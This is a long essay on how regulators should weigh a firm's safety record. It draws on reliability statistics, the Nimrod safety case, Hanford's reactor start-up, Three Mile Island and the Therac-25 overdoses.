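Bishop and Bloomfield list field experience as one source of evidence, along with the design, the development process and testing. The incumbent could use its industrial record to support a claim that the motor will not seize, if it can show that the motor will do similar work in a hospital. That record would not help support the assumption about nurses.

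Safety cases can be expensive. Bishop and Bloomfield report that assessing the protection software for Canada's Darlington nuclear reactor took about 50 person-years, probably more than writing it, and delayed the reactor's start. Judging the work can therefore favour a rich incumbent even if the regulator ignores the firm's name.

### What failure-free operation can show

If a pump has run for a long time without a dangerous failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate. When n independent trials produce no failures, the rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

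Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule of three when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can rule out a death rate much above 1 in 100, but not one of 1 in 200. The rule assumes that future patients will be like past ones.

Some systems have to be far safer than this. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what testing could show about software that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no earlier opinion about it, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

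t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. An even chance of a billion more hours without a failure requires a billion failure-free hours first, which would take a single machine about 114,000 years.

Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and leave the rare ones behind. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure once 40 failures had occurred, and 70 times once 130 had. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

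A mathematical proof can cover cases that testing would never reach. But Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may be inaccurate. Even with a flawless proof that it resumed at the last rate entered, the original drug pump would still have given the overdose.

They returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry about whether they could trust the testing software. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone could show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

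### How much an old record adds

If testing can't establish a very low failure rate, some of the confidence has to come from elsewhere, and the firm's history is an obvious source. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded for all n earlier products. If each product has the same unknown chance of success, and the observer starts with no opinion about that chance, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes it is 11/12, so the next product has a 1 in 12 chance of not succeeding.

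Even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, add that the past successes are also uncertain, because a product that has never failed may contain a fault nobody has triggered.

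The pump maker's record shows how much similarity matters. Suppose its industrial pumps have run for 3,000 unit-years, such as 300 pumps for ten years each, without a dangerous failure. By the rule of three, their failure rate is below about 0.001 a year. Suppose a typical newcomer's drug pump has a rate of 0.01, and the regulator thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the industrial record is relevant to drug pumps. If it isn't, the regulator treats the incumbent like a newcomer. The estimated rate for the incumbent's drug pump is then

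0.3 × 0.001 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.0073

| Failure-free record | Chance that it is relevant | Estimated failures per pump per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 unit-years | 0.3 | 0.0073 |
| 30,000 unit-years | 0.3 | 0.0070 |
| 3,000 unit-years | 0.6 | 0.0046 |
| 3,000 unit-years | 0.9 | 0.0019 |

A record ten times longer hardly changes the estimate, but doubling the chance that the record is relevant cuts the estimate by more than a third. No length of record can bring the estimate below 0.007 while the regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that the record is irrelevant. The firm would do better to show that its pumps will face similar conditions in a hospital than to point to more decades in factories.

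The calculation treats 0.001 as the old failure rate, but it is only an upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using such cautious limits in later calculations can backfire. Using the limit makes little difference here, because even an old rate of zero would give an estimate of 0.0070.

A more important assumption is that an irrelevant record does no harm. If overconfidence made the incumbent's drug pumps fail at 0.015 a year whenever the record was irrelevant, their estimated failure rate would be 0.0108, slightly worse than the newcomer's. People who think a good record misleads can therefore accept the same formula and conclude that the incumbent is less safe than the newcomer.

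In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues worked out a stricter version. Suppose an old safety system fails to respond once in 1,000 times, and an assessor is 99% confident that its replacement is no worse. If the assessor can't say anything about the other 1%, the worst case is that the replacement always fails. The expected failure rate could then be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.011, eleven times the old rate. This shows how a small doubt about whether the replacement is as reliable can outweigh the old system's excellent record, though few people would expect a new system to fail every time, and the researchers call the result extremely conservative.

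### Practices an inspector can look for

The regulator can also examine how the firm works. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which seemed to run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. They looked at air traffic control, a nuclear power company and US Navy aircraft carriers. Kathleen Sutcliffe and Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who worked with Roberts on the carriers, later summarised the habits of these organisations. Their people worry about small failures, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to front-line work. They also prepare to recover from surprises, and in a crisis they let whoever knows most decide, whatever their rank.

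An inspector can look for evidence of these habits at the pump maker. The firm's records might include dated reports of near misses and the design changes that followed, or minutes in which an engineer disputed the accepted cause of a fault. The inspector can also ask when the designers last watched a nurse use the pump and whether the staff have ever rehearsed a recall. A newcomer could pass an inspection like this even where a sixty-year-old firm failed.

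The research is more useful for suggesting questions than for proving that the habits prevent accidents. La Porte and Roberts chose organisations for their apparent success, so they could not show that organisations with bad records lacked the same habits. Geddes found the same mistake in studies of fast-growing economies. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites earlier work in which Leveson considered organisations with both high and low accident rates, and found that managers' commitment to safety was the most important difference between them. An inspector may find commitment harder to verify than a near-miss report, but could check whether managers had ever delayed a profitable product over a safety concern.

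Good engineering practice is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini complained in a 2011 article that users of IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard for electronic systems, still disagreed about what a developer's use of its recommended practices showed about the finished system's dependability.

### Documents written to please an assessor

A firm that has to produce a safety case may try to satisfy the assessor instead of looking for dangers. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Contractors and officials completed it about a year before a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

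The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes the errors in the aircraft's safety case. The safety case listed a fire detection and suppression system where the fire broke out, but that part of the aircraft had none. It stated that a hot-air pipe there was in use only when the engines started, although crews routinely used it throughout a flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the fleet was having about one a fortnight. An official review by the judge Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank and reached the hot pipe. The tank's valve and the pipe had probably both worked as designed.

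The organisations that prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and thought they were only writing down what they already knew. Their trust in that record made them careless about the document that should have tested it. The disaster is therefore evidence against trusting an old record as well as against safety cases.

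*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson has made similar criticisms, including that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Haddon-Cave, in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), recalled recommending the name "Risk Cases" instead, but that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea.

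Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson challenged this in *Review of Leveson Paper*. Even if the rates are higher, safety cases may not be the reason. Offshore oil was already dangerous when Britain began requiring safety cases for it in 1992, in response to a fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

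An assessor can reduce this risk by checking some of the claims against the real machine. Anyone who had flown in a Nimrod could have corrected the mistake about the hot-air pipe, but flight crews at its base did not know the safety case existed. At the pump maker, the assessor could choose ten claims at random, ask nurses and repair staff whether they are true, and test the pump to try to prove them false. An assessor without the skill to do this will be easy to impress with a long document, and audits of AI developers could fail in the same way.

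It also matters when a firm writes its safety case. If the design is already finished, changing it is expensive, and the safety case's writers are tempted to excuse its faults. Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for frontier AI on these grounds. They argue that many of these cases justify releasing a finished model because tests did not find dangerous behaviour. The makers of an aircraft engine, by contrast, would also have to defend the choices they made throughout development.

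### Deciding before the evidence exists

The hardest problem for this view is that direct evidence is scarcest when the regulator most needs it. Before the first drug pump goes on sale, nobody has used one in a hospital. Littlewood and Strigini showed that to conclude from a thousand hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, engineers must essentially believe it before they begin. Littlewood and colleagues describe how assessors who can't do enough testing may turn to their experience of older, similar systems. A famous name is an easy substitute for that experience, and a regulator who refuses to consider it may have little else to judge by.

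Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a successful history and a long failure-free test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

One response is to make safety depend less on the part that nobody can test well enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed more protection, its designers had to provide it separately. Similarly, a drug pump could have a mechanical valve that limits the flow whatever the software does, which would make patients safer whether the software came from the famous firm or the new one.

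The regulator could also approve a few pumps first. If 410 of them ran in hospitals for a year without a dangerous failure, the rule of three would put their failure rate below about 0.0073 a year with 95% confidence. That matches the estimate from 3,000 unit-years in factories, without requiring the regulator to guess whether factories are like hospitals. But if the true rate were 0.0073, about three of the pumps would fail dangerously that year, so hospitals would need to watch the first patients closely. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that accepting a lower standard at the start of a system's life is a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and that people should treat it as one instead of stretching the technical evidence.

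## A chemical company and a boiler maker in nuclear power

Nobody had run a large nuclear reactor when the US government asked DuPont to build one during the Second World War, so the government had no operating records to help it choose a builder. DuPont's engineers gave their first reactor a safety margin that it turned out to need. Babcock & Wilcox, which had made steam boilers since 1867, moved into reactors after the war. It supplied the reactor at Three Mile Island, where the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power happened in 1979.

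### The extra tubes at Hanford

DuPont built the plant at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium for atomic bombs. Its first reactor was a block of graphite about 11 metres high, with horizontal aluminium tubes running through it. Workers loaded the tubes with uranium and pumped water through them to carry away the heat. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. A chain reaction continues only if, on average, at least one of those neutrons splits another atom before it escapes or something else absorbs it.

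Water, aluminium and control rods all absorb neutrons, so the designers had few to spare. They calculated a minimum of about 1,500 full tubes, and DuPont enlarged the design to 2,004.

The operators first started the reactor around midnight on 26 September 1944, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room* recounts. The power rose as planned, then began to fall, and kept falling even after the operators had pulled out all the control rods. By Wednesday evening the reactor had stopped. The physicist John Wheeler worked out that the cause was xenon poisoning, which happens in five steps.

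1. Splitting uranium atoms leaves radioactive iodine among the fragments.
2. Over several hours, the iodine decays into xenon-135.
3. The xenon absorbs neutrons that would otherwise have split uranium.
4. The chain reaction slows down and stops.
5. The xenon decays too, so the reactor can start again, until more xenon builds up.

Wheeler had worried about something like this beforehand. In the museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview* (1986), Babcock, a DuPont chemist who never worked for the boiler maker of the same name, recalled the figures in barns, the unit physicists use for how readily an atom captures neutrons. Wheeler had calculated that the reactor could cope with any fission product below about 150,000 barns, and the strongest absorber then known measured about 50,000. Xenon-135 turned out to measure about 3.5 million.

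The crew overcame the unknown poison by adding uranium, which supplied more neutrons. *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff, 2004) reports that the reactor still shut down after each addition, but more slowly. It finally held steady power with about 1,950 tubes in use. The first irradiated uranium came out on Christmas Day.

By Bankoff's figures, the reactor needed about 450 of its 504 extra tubes. If DuPont had added a quarter to the minimum instead of a third, the reactor would have had 1,875 tubes and could have run only at lower power, if at all. The margin was a sensible precaution, but nobody had sized it to overcome xenon.

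### Who ordered the margin

*Xenon Poisoning*, part of a history of the bomb project, reports that some scientists had objected to the extra tubes and complained that DuPont was too cautious. The DuPont chemist remembered little friction and blamed what there was on young physicists with new doctorates.

Witnesses disagree about who deserves the credit. Bankoff, who worked on the reactor, named Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design effort, and said that a one-third margin was normal practice in chemical engineering. The chemist recalled that he and George Graves, another DuPont man, warned the company's manufacturing director that the reactor would probably not reach its design power. They had to hurry because the shield blocks, which had a hole for each tube, were almost ready to ship.

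*The Control Room* has a third version, which a Hanford veteran told as a story he had heard. In it, DuPont's Crawford Greenewalt asked General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, for 500 more tubes. The museum gives most of the credit to Graves, whose colleagues wrote a poem about his demand for "stuff to spare" in case the physicists had made a mistake.

The disagreement affects how much the case shows about whether reliability carries over to a new technology. If Worthington applied a chemical engineer's rule of thumb, a habit from the old industry saved the reactor. If Graves and the chemist acted on a specific doubt about the reactor's power, DuPont succeeded more because of what its staff had learned about reactors, partly from Wheeler, who was working with them. Both accounts could be true. The witnesses were recalling events from decades earlier, and Bankoff wrote because he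 felt histories had slighted DuPont's engineers. But in every version, people at DuPont wanted more tubes than the physicists' calculation required.

### What Hanford's success leaves out

The extra tubes made the reactor more reliable but no safer. Without them, it would have kept shutting itself down, which would have made it useless for producing plutonium but would not have hurt anyone.

There is some evidence that DuPont took similar care over safety. *Evolution of the Hanford Graphite Reactor Technology* (Toffer, 1989) describes three separate ways of shutting down the earliest reactors: 9 horizontal control rods, 29 vertical ones, and a boron solution in case the vertical rods jammed. Ten electric pumps supplied the cooling water. Their motors had huge flywheels to keep the water moving during a power cut until two steam-driven pumps could take over, and raised tanks could supply water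 if the steam-driven pumps failed too.

Toffer, who worked for the contractor that ran the site, credits the Hanford reactors with a remarkable safety record over 43 years. DuPont left in 1946, so most of that record belongs to other operators. The record also covers only reactor accidents, which were one of several ways Hanford could cause harm. The early reactors used their cooling water once and returned it to the Columbia River with some radioactivity in it. The plants that extracted the plutonium released radioactive iodine into the air, and underground waste tanks later leaked. DuPont's extra fuel tubes did nothing to prevent these releases.

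### Late vessels from a famous boiler maker

Babcock & Wilcox's reputation seemed well suited to nuclear power. Its founders set out to build safer steam boilers, according to Wikipedia's *Babcock & Wilcox*, and it was the main maker of boilers for American warships in the Second World War. BWXT's *165 years of history* records that the company supplied the reactor for the first nuclear merchant ship, launched in 1959, and entered the commercial market with the Indian Point plant in 1962.

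Babcock & Wilcox's first major failure in nuclear power was in making pressure vessels, the reactor part most like a boiler. A pressure vessel is the thick steel container that holds the core, and making one takes thousands of hours of skilled welding. In the late 1960s the company fell badly behind on its orders. Hill (2000), in *The Great Nuclear Fizzle at Old B & W*, attributes this to management so bad that it would have been worrying even in a fly-by-night newcomer. By then the company had been doing nuclear work for 15 years. Strategos' *The Great Nuclear Fizzle at Babcock & Wilcox* (2007), a consultancy's summary of the case, lists strikes, lawsuits and losses. It also reports the view of Harvard professor Wickham Skinner that the managers had never identified what the factory most needed to do well.

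The government's Atomic Energy Commission reported that 11 of the 13 nuclear plants due in 1969 and 1970 were running 2 to 13 months late. In an explanation quoted in *New Reports?* (Davis, 2018), the commission mentioned late vessels but mainly blamed inexperience in building nuclear plants and a shortage of skilled workers. Only Babcock & Wilcox and one other American company could then make large vessels in a factory, so customers had few alternatives until other makers entered the market.

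The vessels were late, but there is little sign that they were unsafe. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Vendor Inspection Report* describes a visit to the firm's Indiana factory in November 1969. The inspectors judged a finished vessel for the Oconee plant fit for service. They found a continuing problem with a vessel for Three Mile Island: its manufacturing records, which the company kept at two sites, were hard to trace. They noted that only vessels made under Babcock & Wilcox contracts had this problem.

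Boiler making had prepared the company to produce sound steel. The inspectors judged the Oconee reactor vessel against a written standard, Section III of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler and pressure vessel code. Engineers had no comparable standard for what operators should do when a small valve stuck open.

### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

In the type of reactor that Babcock & Wilcox sold, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, keeps the pressure steady. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held.

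On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators. The reactor's own water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

When the pressurizer leaks from the top, its water level rises even though the reactor is losing water. As the pressure drops, water elsewhere in the system begins to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators saw the high level, thought the system had too much water, and turned the pumps off.

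After about 20 minutes Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, realised what was happening, and the crew closed a second valve to block the leak. The reactor was at only 9% of full power, and nobody was hurt. Derivan says in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the crew did as Babcock & Wilcox had taught them. The company's instructors insisted that operators never let the emergency pumps fill the pressurizer completely, and failed anyone who broke this rule in an examination. The rule was right for a leak lower in the system, but the company had not understood how the plant would respond to a leak from the steam at the top.

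Henderson and Clark's work would lead one to expect this sort of mistake. Boiler makers knew about valves, pumps, steam and water gauges, but Babcock & Wilcox had missed how these would affect each other in a reactor.

### Warnings that went nowhere

Several people saw the danger in time. On 1 November 1977, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer named Kelly wrote a memo about the incident, suggesting guidelines for operators and asking colleagues for their thoughts. According to Derivan, an engineer named Walters replied nine days later. Walters defended the operators' response as correct for their training and assumed that pressure and water level would rise and fall together, although at Davis-Besse they had just moved in opposite directions.

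The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission, found three more warnings. Early in 1978 a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox strongly urged the company to send operators clear instructions. He wrote that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. In January 1978 an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator, warned that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, also analysed the problem and sent the results to Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, but neither warned the other utilities.

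The valve at Three Mile Island stuck open at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. The operators saw the water level rising and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and much of the core was above water for long periods and was severely damaged. The Kemeny Commission concluded that full emergency cooling would have prevented this damage even with the valve stuck open.

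Very little radiation escaped. The commission expected at most a handful of extra cancer deaths among the 2 million people living within 50 miles, and quite possibly none. It judged that the main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress. It estimated the financial cost at $1 billion to $2 billion or more.

### Who was responsible

Other investigations had blamed the operators. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators' actions turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but found that several organisations had left them unprepared.

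| Organisation | Main failings the commission found |
|---|---|
| Babcock & Wilcox, the supplier | It had warnings from its own engineers but sent utilities no new instructions. |
| The utility | It trained operators poorly for accidents, gave them confusing procedures, and did nothing when one complained about the control room in 1978. |
| The NRC, the regulator | It concentrated on breaks in large pipes, neglected smaller leaks, and did not pass on its own official's warning. |
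| Burns and Roe, the plant's architect-engineer | It never systematically checked how the control room would work in a serious accident. |

Derivan thinks the commission was still too hard on the operators. He blames the supplier's training above all, and suspects that the investigators played this down because the plant's owner was about to sue Babcock & Wilcox. He offers no direct evidence of that motive, and the commission did report that the supplier and the regulator shared the operators' lack of understanding. His argument about the training is stronger, because crews at two plants run by different utilities made the same mistake 18 months apart, and the same company had trained both.

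The owner's lawsuit ended in a settlement in 1983, so no court decided how much of the loss was the supplier's fault. This weakens the argument that a famous firm will be careful because it has a reputation to lose. When four parties could plausibly be blamed for an accident, each can expect less damage to its reputation than if it had acted alone, so each has less reason to take care.

### How a clean record became a conviction

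The Kemeny Commission also asked why so many people had failed to follow up on the warnings. It concluded that after the plants had run for years without any sign of injury to the public, people had gone from believing they were safe enough to being certain of it. Regulators and companies had studied the most dramatic accidents with great care and assumed that a plant able to survive those could survive smaller ones. They also treated compliance with the regulations as if it were safety.

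The record was too short to support such confidence. American plants had run for a little over 400 reactor-years. Even if no accident had injured the public in that time, the rule of three would only put the rate of such accidents below about 1 in 133 reactor-years. At that upper limit, the 72 reactors operating would have one roughly every two years.

The NRC also had better evidence than the clean record. A 1974 government study found that small leaks were much more likely than breaks in large pipes and could have the same consequences. The commission said that, based on the study's figures, an accident like the one at Three Mile Island should have been expected by 1979. But the NRC had not used the study systematically in reviewing designs.

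People here were misled mainly by the record of a whole technology, not by the name of one firm. The commission's overview does not say that regulators were lenient because Babcock & Wilcox made good boilers. The accident also cannot show whether a newcomer would have done better. Derivan says that Westinghouse, another old company that sold reactors, had the same gap in its understanding.

### Did utilities run reactors like coal plants?

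A common and plausible explanation for the accident is that utilities ran their reactors with habits from coal plants. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes the utilities of the 1950s as a staid industry that relied on coal and hydroelectric technology from around 1900. A coal boiler cools down once the fire is out, but reactor fuel keeps producing heat long after the chain reaction stops, so operators have to keep cooling it. A company used to coal might well underestimate how much its staff needed to know about a reactor after shutdown.

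Some of the Kemeny Commission's findings fit this explanation. The operators' training and the control room may have been adequate for normal operation, which is most of what matters in a coal plant, but both were badly deficient in an accident.

However, the operators made the decisive mistake of cutting the cooling water because of a rule about a pressurizer. They had learned that rule in reactor training, not from running coal plants. This was closer to a competency trap, in which practice at one procedure keeps people from noticing that they need another. The regulator also ignored small leaks, though it ran no coal plants. Showing that coal habits mattered would require comparing utilities with similar reactors, some that had run many coal plants and some that had run few. The two incidents point more clearly to the plants' shared supplier.

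According to the article in *Invention & Technology*, demand for electricity was growing so fast by the 1960s that executives became bold and ordered plants of unprecedented size. Many utilities had stopped applying whatever caution they had learned from coal.

### Why the industry began to inspect itself

In 1979 the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and set standards above the legal minimum. The Kemeny Commission supported the idea. It also wanted stricter regulation, but thought that following rules would never guarantee safety. It called for somebody to collect and analyse operating experience from every plant and send the lessons quickly to all the others, which had not happened after Davis-Besse.

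Utilities had a selfish reason to pay for these reforms. The Three Mile Island accident lowered public confidence in the whole industry, including companies that had no connection with the plant. Suppose an accident at one plant would cost its owner $2 billion and each of 40 other utilities $50 million. The others would lose $2 billion in total, so as a group they would have as much reason as the owner to prevent it. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of the reforms, takes its title from this shared risk, and its publisher describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

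INPO's contribution to the later improvement is hard to determine because the NRC changed its training and inspection requirements in the same years. An industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2009) that no member of the public had been injured by radiation from an American commercial plant in over 50 years. That is a good record, but the same kind of evidence had made people overconfident before 1979. Better evidence would show that utilities now hear about near misses at other plants and change their procedures before an accident.

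### Why margin travelled better than learning

DuPont habitually built extra margin into its designs, and at Hanford that margin helped against a danger none of its engineers had identified. Such a habit is fairly easy to carry into a new field, because a few people with authority can decide to add a third more tubes, and the tubes then help whether or not anyone remembers why they are there. Babcock & Wilcox's skill with steel may have carried over in much the same way. The Kemeny Commission thought the equipment at Three Mile Island was good enough that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures.

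Learning from operating events is harder to carry over because it depends on what many people do after the plant has opened. At Hanford, DuPont built and ran the reactor. The people who could explain the shutdown were there when it happened, and Wheeler had the answer within days. In the commercial industry, one company designed the reactor, dozens of others ran plants, and a government agency oversaw them. The crew at Davis-Besse knew what had happened to them, and an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox knew how much worse it could have been, but no one was responsible for making sure the operators at Three Mile Island knew too.

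DuPont's better result may therefore owe as much to this arrangement as to the firm's character. The problem at Hanford was also impossible to ignore because it stopped a reactor in the middle of a war, whereas a valve that stuck for 20 minutes at low power was easy to record and forget. A regulator assessing a firm with a famous record could ask for the last ten minor incidents with its products and when each customer received a warning.

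## A reactor builder's radiation machine and a seat-belt maker's airbags

In March 1986 a hospital physicist in Texas asked Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) for a list of earlier overdoses by its new radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, after one had apparently injured a patient. By his account, AECL's staff told him they knew of none. Therac-25s had already overdosed three people at other hospitals, and AECL had sent an engineer to investigate one of those accidents.

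AECL was a Canadian government company whose main business was nuclear reactors. Takata was a Japanese company that made its name in seat belts and later sold airbag inflators that burst and killed drivers. Each firm entered from a neighbouring field, and the danger came from a part of the new product that its old work had hardly involved: the software in AECL's radiation machine and the explosives in Takata's inflators.

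### Software in place of interlocks

In the early 1970s AECL worked with a French company, CGR, on two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both were existing CGR designs with a computer added for convenience. They kept their interlocks, the switches and circuits that stop the beam if something is out of place. So AECL's record in radiation therapy was partly CGR's, and came from machines that did not depend on software for safety.

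AECL designed the Therac-25 around a computer from the start. Leveson and Turner, who drew on lawsuits and government files, found that the company decided not to duplicate all the old interlocks and relied on software for much of what they had done. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 code and borrowing routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about the borrowed routines until after the accidents.

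The interlocks mattered because the machine could treat patients in two ways. It treated shallow tumours with a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the skin. It treated deeper ones with X-rays, made by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, and a filter below the target absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, nothing would weaken it before it reached the patient.

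AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 but left out programming errors. It assumed that testing had reduced them, and considered only computer failures caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

A reactor builder might have known not to rely on one safeguard, since even the first Hanford reactor had three separate ways of shutting down. AECL also had people who worked on safety-critical software, in a different division from the one that made medical machines. That division had written the shutdown software of a nuclear plant, which analysts examined in 1989 in one of the few studies of its kind. Whatever that division knew about safety had not protected the medical division's patients.

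### The eight-second fault

The two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986 happened in the same way.

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, when the patient needed electrons, and moved to the bottom of the screen.
2. One part of the program began setting up the strong X-ray beam, including magnets that took about eight seconds to adjust.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, changed "x" to "e", and returned to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds.
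4. Another part of the program read the correction and turned the turntable to the electron position.
5. The first part looked for corrections only at the start of the eight seconds, so it missed this one and kept the X-ray settings.
6. The program never checked that the beam and the turntable matched. The screen showed "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on.

The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals didn't explain. The display also incorrectly indicated that the first patient had received far too little radiation, because the overdose had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to continue. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. The patient died five months later, and the second Tyler patient died within three weeks of being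 overdosed.

The Therac-20 had the same fault. After hearing about the accidents at Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked into an old problem with the centre's Therac-20. Its fuses blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, and then the problem went away for months. Borger found that the students were triggering the bug by editing their entries in unusual ways. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug blew fuses but injured no one.

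The Therac-20 is the clearest example so far of a misleading safety record. Its lack of injuries was evidence that its circuits worked, but AECL reused its code and left the circuits out of the Therac-25. The new machine's designers would have learned more from a record of the Therac-20's blown fuses.

The Therac-25 also had its own record of reliability. In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to the book *Safeware*, Leveson writes that the machine's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety. By the rule of three, even 30,000 treatments without an overdose would only put the overdose rate below about 1 in 10,000 treatments. For a patient who needed 25 treatments, that allows a risk of up to about 1 in 400.

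### How AECL answered complaints

After each of the first four accidents, AECL found a reason to think the machine was safe.

| Accident | AECL's response |
|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | It told the hospital's physicist that the malfunction he suspected was not possible. |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | It blamed a faulty switch, though it could not reproduce the fault, and claimed that its repair made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. |
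| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | It sent two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the injury, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | Its engineer said an overdose was impossible, and the company suggested an electric shock instead. |

These answers affected what hospitals did. The physicist at Yakima later said the staff did not believe an overdose had occurred because AECL had just claimed such a large improvement in safety. The hospital in Tyler put its machine back into use on 7 April, and the second overdose there happened four days later.

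In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had already recommended a better safeguard, a sensor independent of the computer that would check the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986, but AECL did not install it. The sensor would probably have prevented the sixth overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, when the beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant for use with the beam off.

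A different bug caused that accident. The program counted its passes through a set-up routine and checked the turntable whenever the count was not zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button when the count was zero. If each press were randomly timed, a tester who pressed the button 100 times would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding the fault.

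### How the Therac-25 reached hospitals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only a pre-market notification for the Therac-25, not the approval it would require for a wholly new kind of device. In a pre-market notification, a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on sale. The Therac-25 treated the same diseases with the same kinds of beam as older machines, but it stopped the beam differently. A comparison of what the machines did for patients could easily miss that difference.

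A three-year-old company could also have used the notification route, since it did not depend on AECL's name. But customers were more inclined to trust an old firm. A medical physicist whom Leveson and Turner quote admitted that people in the field had assumed manufacturers knew how to design for safety because they had "been in the business a long time".

Once the FDA became involved, it rejected AECL's first letter to hospitals, which told them to disable an editing key without describing the danger, and sent back several versions of the company's repair plan. Its reviewers complained that AECL seemed to have little documentation for the software and no plan for testing it. The final plan, in July 1987, included the independent turntable sensor and a circuit that would cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did.

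### Takata crosses the bridge

Takata began as a textile mill in 1933 and moved into seat belts. In the mid-1980s Honda hoped Takata would sew airbags from the same sturdy cloth. Juichiro Takada, who led the family firm, refused at a Honda party at New Year 1985, according to *Takata's deadly air bags*, a Reuters series by Klayman, Kubota and colleagues. "We cannot cross a bridge that is so dangerous," he told Saburo Kobayashi, the engineer in charge of Honda's airbag programme. Takada feared that one mistake could ruin the company.

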